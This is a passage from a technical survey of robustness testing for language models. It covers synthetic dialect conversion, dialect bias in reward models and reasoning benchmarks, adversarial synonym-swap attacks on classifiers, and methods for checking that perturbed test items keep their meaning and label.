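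Three speakers from Atlanta judged the grammatical changes in 2,556 converted sentences. At least two of the three accepted 91.4 to 97.9 percent of the changes, depending on the rule. They unanimously accepted 57.9 to 85.3 percent, so they often disagreed about individual cases.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of RoBERTa trained on standard English. For the last column, speakers either approved the converted sentence or wrote their own version.

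| Task | Standard | Grammar rules only | All rules | Checked by speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Duplicate questions | 90.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Inference (RTE) | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 |

Most losses were between 1 and 3 points, but scores rose on the small RTE set. On the first four tasks, grammar alone accounted for more than half of the loss from the full set of rules.

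### Extending the rules to fifty dialects

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 50 dialects of English. The researchers wrote rules for 189 of the 235 grammatical features that linguists have recorded across 75 varieties in the eWAVE database. Wherever a feature could occur, its rule is applied with a probability of 100 percent if the feature is obligatory in that dialect, 60 percent if it is moderately common, 30 percent if it is rare and 0 percent if it is absent or undocumented. For example, converting a text to Indian English can turn "I got it from the store" into "I got from the store".

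Seventy-two speakers of ten dialects checked about 19,000 sentence pairs. This produced accuracy figures for 92 rules, while the others had too few examples. Of the 92, 74 scored above 95 percent and only two scored below 85. Only one of the 72 speakers spoke urban African American English, so the check gives little direct evidence about that dialect.

A transformed text can contain errors even when each rule scores well. If a passage contains ten changes and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being acceptable, about 60 percent of such passages will have no errors. Speakers accepted 82.7 percent of conversions into Chicano English but 66.1 percent of those into Indian English, which contained more changes.

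The tests used models that are now old. On CoQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark, RoBERTa's F1 score was 81.8 on the standard questions, 81.5 on Chicano English, 79.1 on Appalachian, 76.6 on urban African American, 76.1 on Indian and 68.8 on Singapore English. The paper gives the loss on Singapore English as 18.9 percent, but this divides the drop by the lower score. As a share of the standard score, the loss is 15.9 percent. T5-3B, a larger model, translated questions into database queries, and its exact-match accuracy fell from 71.7 to 60.7 percent on Singapore English.

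### Reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used the VALUE rules to test 17 reward models, which score a chatbot's replies. Developers train chatbots to produce high-scoring replies, so how a reward model scores replies can affect how the chatbot writes.

The test items came from RewardBench, where each prompt has a better and a worse reply. Mire and colleagues removed the programming items, which left 1,843. They converted the prompts and both replies into dialect with ten of VALUE's grammar rules, then ten rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation. A reward model is correct if it gives the better reply the higher score.

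Accuracy fell by an average of 4 points. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 points, and 12 of the 17 were statistically significant. In one example, a model correctly preferred a refusal when the standard prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" After conversion to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred a reply that gave the number 1234. The same model's overall accuracy fell by only 1 point.

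Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same reply in the two varieties. All 17 models scored the standard version higher on average. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation, was between 0.44 and 1.03, a medium to large effect by the usual convention.

On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, d ranged from −0.65 to 0.34. Nine models significantly preferred African American English, six significantly preferred standard English and two showed no significant preference. Mire and colleagues suggest that these texts were unlike the usual inputs, since most were tweets and none had a prompt. The direction of translation may also matter. In RewardBench, the standard text was the original, while most of the human pairs started from a tweet in African American English that someone translated. A model that prefers original text to translations would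 favour standard English in RewardBench and African American English in most of the human pairs.

The speakers' check doesn't rule this out. Mire and colleagues rely on VALUE's finding that each grammar rule was at least 91.4 percent accurate, but that figure comes from judging single changes in GLUE sentences. Students who speak the dialect rated the respelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One converted reply has "uploat" for "upload".

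The models also preferred a standard reply when the prompt was in African American English, with effects between 0.34 and 0.85. Mire and colleagues present this as bias, but some speakers may also prefer standard replies. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), speakers rated text chatbots less favourably as the density of dialect features in the chatbots' replies increased. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the models serve these speakers poorly, because users of any dialect presumably want the reward model to identify the better answer.

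### Rewriting with a language model

*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite text but restricts it to dialect features that native speakers have approved. It covers nine national varieties, including Irish, Indian and Nigerian English, but not African American English.

1. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 search the web for differences in vocabulary and spelling, and another model filters the list. The candidate grammar features come from eWAVE.
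2. Linguists and other native speakers rate how common each feature is. They also say whether a chatbot should use it in its own replies.
3. A language model writes a conversation in standard American English.
4. A model changes the vocabulary and spelling, then applies the grammar rules one at a time. When it received all the grammar rules together, it tended to fall back on standard grammar.
5. Further checks correct the model's mistakes, such as changing "eggplant" to "aubergine" in Australian English, where "eggplant" is normal.

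For an Irish user, DialectLLM turns "organize my linen closet" into "organise me hot press". Trans-EnV, an earlier system that applies eWAVE rules without changing vocabulary or spelling, produced "Thou have any tips for keeping sheets neat", which Irish annotators called archaic. Native speakers preferred the DialectLLM version in 98.8 percent of comparisons.

The annotators agreed with eWAVE's frequency ratings only 34 percent of the time. For some dialects, they thought a chatbot should avoid up to 90 percent of the features. Testers who want to imitate users should therefore use the conversations built from features of users' language, not the version intended for chatbot replies.

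The 98.8 percent figure compares two kinds of artificial text, so it doesn't show that DialectLLM's text resembles what people write. Some indirect evidence suggests a resemblance. After training on DialectLLM conversations, Qwen3-8B identified the dialect of real texts 58.3 percent of the time, up from 38.9 percent. The conversations must therefore contain some of the same clues as real text, though perhaps not in the same proportions. The accompanying benchmark tests whether models can identify a dialect or pick a matching reply, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose on ordinary tasks.

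### Questions rewritten by speakers

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, paid 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions in programming, maths, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and non-speakers checked the essential information. The resulting benchmark is called ReDial. These are some of the pass rates from late 2024, in percent:

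| Model | Standard | African American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |

Planning questions make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for about four fifths of GPT-4o's loss. Its pass rate on them fell from 78.3 to 31.2 percent. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-4o's overall loss shrank to 4.3 points.

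Some of the rewrites changed the problem. One logic question begins "All bears in zoos are not wild", which became "All bears in zoos ain't considered wild". Strictly, the conclusion that not all bears are wild no longer follows, because people could be wrong about which bears are wild. In another rewrite, a man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and 15 more on Sunday than on Saturday. Lin and colleagues treat GPT-4o's confused response as a reasoning error, but the question contradicts itself. Rewrites by dialect speakers therefore need to be checked for changes in meaning, just as a program's rewrites do.

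The speakers also rewrote the instructions for formatting the answer, for example changing "encode the final answer" to "wrap that answer up". Some failures could therefore come from the format of the reply rather than from the reasoning.

### Does converted text behave like authentic text?

Multi-VALUE and ReDial report opposite results. RoBERTa lost 5.7 points on questions that Multi-VALUE had converted to Indian English, but 4.1 on the version corrected by speakers. The corrected version isn't independent evidence, though, because speakers edited the converted questions and could simply remove bad changes, which would tend to make the questions easier.

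Lin and colleagues applied the Multi-VALUE rules to the standard ReDial questions and tested five models. For all but Phi-3-Mini, even the densest conversion reduced performance much less than the human rewrites did. The human rewrites also differed in phrasing and conversational style, and a few changed the content, so the gap doesn't come only from dialect grammar.

Converted text can contain far more dialect features than speakers use. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, sampled 100 five-turn stretches of conversation from interviews. They chose African American interviewers who were close to the speaker, which should have encouraged natural speech. A linguist looked for five grammatical features, including habitual "be" and negative concord. Thirty-seven stretches contained none of them, and only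 22 contained more than one. A test that uses every feature at every opportunity therefore doesn't represent these speakers' ordinary conversation.

Rules can also produce too little dialect. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) describes rules for regional dialects such as that of Jeolla, in South Korea. The rules came from conversation and had few places to apply in written prose. Even when they were applied wherever possible, the text was less dialectal than real speech because the rules covered too few features. Multi-VALUE has a similar gap because it leaves out vocabulary.

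When language models write dialect text without such rules, their output has its own patterns. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compares model output with human tweets. The figures below are occurrences per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | People | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Dropped linking verb | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
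| "Done" for a completed action | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

GPT-4o matched the human rate for dropped linking verbs but used habitual "be" twice as often. Exaggerating a few well-known features can produce a stereotype. In *Finding A Voice*, chatbots told to use a lot of dialect mostly respelled words to suggest an accent, with more than three such spellings per turn.

### When the labels depend on dialect

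Changing the dialect of an arithmetic problem doesn't change its answer. The correct toxicity label is harder to establish, because it usually comes from human raters, and the dialect can affect their judgement. Mire and colleagues cite 2019 work by Sap and colleagues, which found that tweets in African American English were more likely to get an "offensive" label.

Labeling errors can hide a classifier's bias. Suppose raters wrongly label 20 of 100 harmless dialect tweets as offensive, and a classifier flags only those 20. Its measured false-positive rate is zero, although its true rate is 20%.

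Converting harmless tweets in standard English and keeping their labels avoids the problem only if the conversion adds nothing that could reasonably count as offensive. VALUE's dictionary lists variants of a racial slur as replacements for "dude". One of VALUE's rules turns "I divorced him" into "I divorced his ass", which is grammatical in the dialect and not necessarily an insult. The speakers in Atlanta found such constructions sensitive, so Ziems and colleagues excluded them from the validation, but the rule changed 31 percent of the film-review items. A toxicity or sentiment test should leave out changes like these or have speakers of the dialect label both versions.

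### Is feature density a measure of severity?

Feature density is the concentration of dialect features in a text. It is easy to adjust, and some researchers vary it as they would a typo rate. Lin and colleagues set the density of the Multi-VALUE rules to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent and found that losses generally grew with density. Density can also reflect real differences in language use. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) measures it in posts from Southern California by averaging several feature scores, each between 0 and 1. A neighbourhood's average density correlated at 0.68 with the percentage of its residents who were African American.

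The objection to grading dialect by severity is that severity normally means how far a text has moved from a clean original. On that scale, standard English always has a severity of zero, and a person who uses many dialect features counts as writing badly damaged text. Speakers also vary their use of dialect features with the situation and the person they are talking to, so the highest severity level may not correspond to any real speaker. Lin and colleagues' own results show that dialect affects models differently from simple noise. They added typos to standard questions until the questions were as unpredictable to models as the dialect versions, and the larger models still did worse on the dialect.

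Density also weights all features equally, though their effects differ. For each rule in VALUE, the error rate is k / N, where N is the number of inference items that the model answered correctly before the rule changed them, and k is the number of those that it got wrong afterward.

| Feature | Error rate | N |
|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | 6.9% | 625 |
| Vocabulary and spelling | 5.9% | 4,902 |
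| Dropped auxiliary or linking verb | 4.2% | 1,477 |
| "Been" and "done" | 3.1% | 457 |
| Verb endings | 2.9% | 1,526 |

Two texts with the same density can be very different tests. Plotting accuracy against density is reasonable as long as the axis is labeled "density" and marks the range that speakers use. The general scales for grading severity suit errors better than dialects.

The measured density of dialect features matters more than the program's setting, because even a setting of 100 percent changes little in a text with few places where the features can be applied. Automatic measurement is unreliable. With De Timmerman and colleagues' basic prompts, GPT-4.1 mini found most of the features, but about half of its detections were wrong.

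Per-feature error rates are more useful for finding and fixing faults, provided the report gives the number of items checked for each feature. VALUE's highest rate, 9.1 percent for negative inversion ("don't nobody know"), comes from one error in eleven items. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 41 percent, which is too wide to rank this rule against the others.

Fairness evaluations should mainly report the difference in accuracy between dialects on matched questions, along with both accuracies. Llama 3 8B, for example, had nearly equal accuracy in both dialects on ReDial but failed about half the questions in each. Cost can also differ between groups. When Lin and colleagues told models to restate each question in standard English first, scores on the dialect questions generally improved but stayed below the models' ordinary scores on the standard-English questions.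 The replies also got longer, so a dialect speaker who pays by the token would pay more than a standard-English speaker for less accurate answers.

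## Checking that a changed text keeps its meaning and its label

Every family of changes described so far has produced some invalid test items, such as a "lukewarm" film and an apple-pie problem that contradicts itself. Testers can ask people to check a sample, use a program to filter every item, or do both. This choice can affect the results more than the choice of model does. In one experiment, a stricter filter cut an attack's success rate against the same type of classifier from 87 to 11 percent.

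### Four constraints on an edit

Morris and colleagues divide the constraints on an edited text into four kinds and illustrate all four with the Shakespeare line from the first section, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Condition | Edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
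| Overlap | Few characters change | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", with other words scrambled too |
| Non-suspicion | The text doesn't look altered | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

The purpose of the edit determines which constraints matter. A plagiarist trying to get an essay past a checker needs it to stay grammatical. People who download a pirated PDF don't mind if someone has altered the text to evade a filter, so the edits can be noticeable. A typo test is meant to break the grammaticality constraint. An accuracy test depends mainly on the semantics constraint, which comes closest to guaranteeing that the original answer is still correct.

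### How readers rated two attacks

Morris and colleagues checked how well two synonym-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, met their constraints. GeneticAttack searches by combining and varying the most promising edits over many rounds. For each pairing of attack and dataset, they drew 100 edits that had fooled a sentiment classifier and collected ten ratings of each from paid online workers. The workers saw the original and edited passages side by side, in random order, with the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

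Workers gave TextFooler's edits an average score of 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Both are well below 4, the minimum that Morris and colleagues propose and the level at which readers agree on average that the meaning survived. The workers often disagreed, and the most popular of the five options averaged only about five of the ten votes.

Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" the two texts were, which is an easier test to pass. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when a differing word reverses the meaning.

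In a separate task, workers saw a mixture of original and edited film reviews and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They flagged 57 percent of the edited reviews and 19 percent of the originals. Without the originals for comparison, a researcher might have attributed the whole 57 percent to the edits.

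### What a stricter filter does to the attack

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but accepts fewer edits. To set the new limits, they first showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity between swapped words at 0.9. TextFooler's original minimum was 0.7 according to Jin and colleagues and 0.5 according to Morris and colleagues.

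Next, they generated edits at five cut-offs for whole-passage similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had readers rate 100 edits at each. At 0.98, readers agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning. TFAdjusted also rejects edits that introduce errors the grammar checker LanguageTool can detect.

Here are the results against BERT. Readers rated only the first three datasets.

| Dataset | Rating, TextFooler | Rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
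|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| SNLI inference | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI inference | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Another table in the same paper gives TextFooler's success on the short film reviews as 91.1 percent, but the fall is large with either figure. BERT was equally robust in both columns, so a success rate depends on the filter as well as the model. A rate published without its filter is nearly meaningless.

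Most of the effect came from the limit on individual words. When Morris and colleagues removed that limit and kept the others, the success rate on the short film reviews rose from 10.6 to 52.9 percent. Removing the sentence limit instead raised it to 28.7 percent, and removing the grammar check to only 11.6 percent.

A strict filter also rejects good edits, so the lower success rate doesn't measure BERT's true fragility either. In one of ten randomly chosen attempts that Morris and colleagues published, TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", a reasonable swap. TFAdjusted found no acceptable edit for that review. Not all the accepted edits are valid, since an average rating of 4 can include some edits that readers rated 2. The share of film reviews that a valid synonym swap could flip is probably between 10.6 and 86.6 percent, and the experiment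 can't narrow that range much.

### Whether readers still give the same label

A rating of how well a changed text keeps its meaning doesn't show whether the correct label changed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this by asking readers to label the sentiment of the texts themselves. They used nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers, with texts of up to 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and the film-review site Rotten Tomatoes. Of the 378 participants, 178 were volunteers and the other 200 were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific.

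Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five originals, one at a time. They labelled each text as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and guessed whether a computer had altered it. No participant saw both versions of a text in this part. In a later part, they saw four more altered texts next to their originals and rated how well each one kept the original's meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

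Readers gave the correct label to 71.86 percent of the altered texts and 88.78 percent of the originals. The attacks differed widely:

| Attack | Correct label | Meaning (1 to 4) | Readers saw added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 16.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 39.1% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 48.0% |
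| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 34.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 50.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 43.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 47.0% |

BAE, CLARE and BERT-ATTACK are among the four attacks worst at preserving labels. They take their substitutes from masked language models, whose suggestions often change the meaning. The last four attacks in the table did not differ significantly from the originals, but this doesn't prove that they are harmless. IGA's figure comes from only 88 ratings, so its margin of error is about 7 points.

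Here too, some edits preserved the label better than the meaning. Kuleshov's edits kept the label as well as almost any others, but their meaning rating was close to 2, or "somehow" preserved. TextFooler also did much better on labels than on meaning. The strict meaning filter may therefore have rejected many items that were usable for a sentiment test, so BERT may be more fragile than the 10.6 percent suggests.

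#### What the 28 percent includes

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants would put 28.14 percent of altered texts in a different class from the original. That figure includes the mistakes people make on any text, since participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22 percent of the originals. The difference is about 17 percentage points.

Even 17 percent isn't quite the share of spoiled labels. Suppose a share v of the edits truly reversed the sentiment, and readers misjudge 11.22 percent of texts whether edited or not. They would then match the old label on the unspoiled texts that they read correctly and on the spoiled texts that they misread:

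0.7186 = (1 − v) × 0.8878 + v × 0.1122

This gives v ≈ 0.22. If the edits instead made some texts so unclear that readers had to guess, 0.5 replaces 0.1122, and the share of such texts is about 44 percent. Both probably happened to some extent. Participants rated the clarity of the altered texts at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

#### More changed words did not mean more wrong labels

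Dyrmishi and colleagues spread altered texts over eight levels of change, up to 40 percent of words, and found no significant correlation between the amount of change and whether readers gave the correct label. They found none even though two of the attacks that best preserved labels, FGA and IGA, never changed more than 20 percent of words, which should have made light edits look safer.

The likely reason is that a single bad swap can reverse a review's meaning, even though many good swaps can leave it intact. Heavier editing did make texts less clear and more suspicious. Limiting the number of changed words can therefore help keep texts natural, but this study provides no evidence that it protects the label.

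#### Labels in abuse detection

Whether an altered text keeps its label depends as much on the task as on the attack. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) had five workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts on a five-point scale. About 81 percent of the labels survived in datasets of abusive comments, but only about 51 percent in sentiment datasets. One reason may be that an abusive comment often contains several insults, so it stays abusive after a program replaces one of them, whereas the opinion in a short review can depend on a single word. For example, one attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic".

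The 51 percent is much lower than the 72 percent in the other study, partly because Asthana and colleagues used a stricter rule. They counted a label as lost even when the median rating was exactly in the middle of the scale, so reviews that became vague failed along with those that reversed. They also didn't subtract the workers' ordinary disagreement with the dataset.

### What each automatic check misses

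Having people check every item in a large test is too slow and expensive, so most testers use a program for some of the checking. Each kind of program misses different errors.

**Edit distance** is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It is a poor guide to meaning, as the first section showed, but it helps catch a program that has changed nothing or garbled the whole text.

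**Sentence embeddings** are vectors that a program called an encoder computes from whole texts. The usual check accepts an edit if the cosine similarity between the original text's vector and the edited text's vector is above a cut-off. Texts that share most of their words tend to get similar vectors, so this check can miss a changed negation. TextFooler's check accepted changes from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" and from "why either is impossible" to "why either is conceivable". Both are among the ten random attempts that Morris and colleagues published, so such misses may be common, though ten examples are too few to give a reliable rate.

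A similar weakness appeared in *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much edits changed language models' next-token predictions. In all four small models tested, adding or removing a negation changed the predictions less than typos did. In the standard transformer, the average difference was 0.028 for negation and 0.227 for typos, where zero means identical predictions. The negation and typo tests used different sentences, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small change in a model's output is poor evidence of a small change in meaning.

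A similarity cut-off chosen for one encoder doesn't transfer to another, so a new encoder needs a new cut-off, set with pairs that people have rated. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose 0.98 for a particular BERT encoder. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues compared original and edited prompts with a different encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and found an average similarity of 0.962. That average is below 0.98, but this doesn't show that the edits changed the meaning, because encoders use the scale differently. The average isn't strong evidence that the meaning was preserved either, unless we know how the same encoder scores pairs such as "greater than" and "less than".

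Changing one word usually moves the vector of a 200-word review less than that of a ten-word sentence, so a fixed cut-off tends to allow more changes in long texts.

**Entailment models** perform the inference task described earlier. Two statements mean the same if each follows from the other, so the tester should run the model in both directions. "She bought a car" follows from "She bought a red car", but the reverse is not true because the first sentence doesn't mention the colour. These models should handle negation better than embeddings do, because their training includes contradictions.

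But these models can fail on the edits they would have to check. TextFooler fooled BERT on nearly every inference item it attacked, and the models in the TextFlint study often missed a changed number. Newer models are presumably better, but testers should measure this on their own edits. Testers also have to turn both versions of a question into statements before using this check, because a question is neither true nor false.

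Grammar checkers don't detect whether a fluent sentence has kept its meaning. In the study of nine attacks, readers thought CLARE added grammatical errors to only 16.4 percent of texts, the lowest figure in the table, yet it tied for worst at preserving labels. IGA was the best at preserving labels, though readers thought it added errors to 47.0 percent of texts. Rejecting ungrammatical edits could therefore remove many valid test items and keep many invalid ones.

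Grammar checkers also miss errors that people notice. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7 percent of the altered texts, while readers thought the edits had introduced errors in 40.6 percent. LanguageTool does catch some mistakes typical of edited text. Across 3,115 edits by TextFooler and GeneticAttack, Morris and colleagues found the wrong verb form after "to", as in "want to knew", 123 times in the edited texts and twice in the originals.

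### LLM judges

A large language model used as a judge can read both texts and answer directly whether the meaning and label have stayed the same, which none of the other checks can do. But it can make the same kinds of mistake as the model under test. Tran found that the judge gave low same-meaning rates to character changes, such as look-alike letters and invisible spaces. He notes that people can still recover the meaning, so these changes probably misled the judge.

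Judges also accept bad edits. In one of Tran's published examples, a program turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the two as having the same meaning. Asking a judge several times doesn't necessarily help. Tran took three answers per pair with the randomness setting at zero, so the answers would nearly always be identical.

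A judge may also favour its own writing. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and rated them. Three human experts also rated them, and about 98 percent of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-4o's rating matched the rounded human average 83 percent of the time, but such agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the ratings are high. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ratings was 0.447, so GPT-4o was only moderately good at telling better paraphrases from worse ones.

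### Why one judge accepted 99.8 percent and another 74

Two validation results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8 percent of the judged edits in Brittlebench kept all the crucial information, while Tran's judge rated only 74 percent of the word-level changes in perturber as having the same meaning. Both sets of edits include typos, deleted common words, and split and merged words.

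#### The Brittlebench check

Romanou and colleagues concentrated on those four kinds of edit, the ones most likely to cause trouble. They used GPT-5 to check 100 examples of each kind from each of six benchmarks, 2,400 in all, for edits that had damaged information needed for the correct answer. It found only five. For example, splitting a phrase such as "greater than" could obscure the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" could make the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

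The five failures came from only two benchmarks and two kinds of edit. Those combinations contained at most 400 examples, so their failure rate was at least 1.25 percent, six times the overall rate.

The 99.8 percent figure also comes from GPT-5, and the human experts seem to have been stricter. Three experts judged 35 examples from each combination of benchmark and edit. Their raw agreement was 89.2 percent, so at least one expert must have reported damage on a tenth or more of the examples. The experts agreed with GPT-5 on 94.0 percent. If these figures cover only the sampled edits, with no deliberately bad examples mixed in, most of the remaining 6 percent must be edits that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted, because GPT-5 almost never reported damage. A preservation rate of around 94 percent would then be closer to the experts' view. That is still high, but 6 percent of invalid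 items matters when accuracy drops by only a few points.

#### The perturber check

Tran's judge compared 313 pairs of original and changed texts. Changes to formatting, padding and conventions such as quotation marks all scored 1.00. Edits classed as natural averaged 0.67 overall. As a control, Tran included edits that deliberately change the content, such as hidden instructions, and these scored 0.15. The judge could therefore detect large changes, but hidden instructions are probably easier to spot than a slightly wrong synonym.

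Tran also measured edit distance to check that the judge wasn't simply approving texts that had barely changed. Larger edits tended to get worse verdicts, with a rank correlation of −0.37. Tran chose edit distance because it seemed nearly independent of the verdicts, but −0.37 isn't close to zero. The correlation for embedding similarity was 0.57.

The figures come from six short inputs, including "What is the capital of France" and a sentence about a quick brown fox. The fifteen word-level edits therefore produce at most ninety pairs, and one unusual input could shift the score considerably. Tran describes the inputs as a small test set meant to show that the method works, not to establish a validated ranking of edits.

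#### Same answer or same message

Much of the gap may arise because GPT-5 checked whether an edit preserved the label, while Tran's judge checked whether it preserved the meaning. For example, the answer to the edited text "I'm really eager to know the capital of France" is still Paris, so the edit passes the label check. It could fail the meaning check because it adds how the writer feels. Tran accepts that a judge can reasonably treat such an addition as a changed message.

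The same applies to several of perturber's word-level changes. Stretching "so" into "sooo" adds emphasis, and replacing a word with a near-synonym can alter the tone, but neither usually changes the answer to a science question. A sentence about a fox has no correct answer to preserve, so a judge can assess only whether its meaning has changed.

The whole gap between 99.8 and 74 percent can't be attributed to the criterion, because the studies also used different edits, texts and judges. A direct comparison would ask one judge both questions about the same pairs, which neither study did. Until someone does, the two figures shouldn't be used to rank the two sets of edits.

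If a test has fixed answers, it is enough to check that the changed text still has the same correct answer, and a stricter check would discard good items. In summarization or conversation, a change of tone or emphasis can justify a different reply, so the tester should check that the message is the same.

### How to audit a test

An audit uses human ratings of a sample to estimate how many of the changed texts are valid. It can also show whether an automatic check is good enough to filter the rest.

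The first step is to write the questions for raters. To check labels, the rater sees one version of a text and is asked for the answer to the task. To check meaning, the rater sees both versions and is asked whether the changes preserve the meaning, not whether the texts are similar.

In a survey of readers, "yes" should mean the same thing throughout. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether a text respected grammar rules, with "yes" as the good answer, and later asked whether an edit introduced errors, with "yes" as the bad one. They report the surprising result that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors. They also report that CLARE, the attack with the most errors when readers saw the text alone, had the fewest when readers saw it beside the original. The most likely explanation seems to be that "yes, it respects the rules" was accidentally counted as "yes, it has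 errors", which would account for both results.

A stratified sample for raters should divide the items by perturbation family, amount of change, task and correct label, and draw from each group separately. It should also separate items where the model's answer flipped from those where it didn't, because invalid edits are likely to be more common among the flips. The estimate of the overall rate then weights each group by its real size. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items flipped, and raters accept 70 percent of the sampled flips and 96 percent of the rest. The estimated share of valid items is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 96 = 93.4 percent, even though about 30 percent of the flips are invalid.

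It helps to mix in a similar number of unedited texts, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did, to measure how often raters disagree with the dataset's labels even when the text hasn't changed. Ideally, these are the originals of the edited texts, with each version going to a different rater. A few edits that deliberately change the meaning are also useful. About 5 percent of the paraphrases that the Brittlebench experts rated were deliberately poor, which helped to show whether the experts were using the whole scale.

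Raters should work blind, without knowing which version is the original, what the model answered or which result the researchers expect. Anyone who wrote the edits shouldn't rate them. Raters of dialect text should speak the dialect, and raters of technical questions should be specialists. For sentiment labels, ordinary readers may be enough. In the study of nine attacks, native speakers and people with limited English gave the correct label about equally often, though native speakers noticed more added grammatical errors.

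**Report agreement in more than one way.** Use at least two raters per item, and preferably three or more. Raw agreement is the share of items on which they give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. Both can be misleadingly low when nearly every item is valid. Suppose two raters both accept 94 of 100 edits, and each rejects three that the other accepts. Raw agreement is 94 percent, but chance agreement is 94.2 percent, so kappa is slightly below zero. The raters agree that most edits are valid but never reject the same one. Publishing the count for each combination of verdicts makes this visible.

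If a check of 35 items finds none invalid, the true rate of invalid items could still be as high as 8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 100 items, the upper limit is 3 percent. A tester who wants to detect a one-point drop in accuracy needs a larger sample than one who expects a drop of 20 points.

Testers should decide beforehand how to handle items that raters reject. If raters keep rejecting the same kind of edit, such as deleted negations, testers should fix the rule and generate the texts again. If the failures are scattered, an automatic check can filter the unrated items if it catches the rejected items in a test. The same filter should apply whether or not the model answered correctly, because removing doubtful items only when the model got them wrong makes it look more robust than it is. Testers should report how many items the filter removed and the accuracy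 drop with and without them.

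## Grading the severity of a text change

To find out how much damage a model can take, a tester has to apply the same kind of change at several levels and have some reason to call one level worse than another. For images, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied each of their fifteen corruptions at five such levels, which gives 75 damaged copies of the ImageNet test photographs. Each level is a setting in a program, such as fog density, and raising it thickens the fog in every photograph.

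Text has no continuous scale of severity. A program can change one word or two, but nothing in between, and the second change may do more harm than the next twenty. Testers have used several substitutes for such a scale, and each fails in some cases.

### Counting the edits

The most common scale is the edit rate, the share of words or characters changed. LANTERN and MULTYPO use it to set their typo levels. An edit rate of 10 percent means 2 changed words in a 20-word question and 20 in a 200-word passage. If each edit independently has a 1 percent chance of changing the correct answer, the question has about a 2 percent chance of ending up with the wrong label, and the passage about 18 percent.

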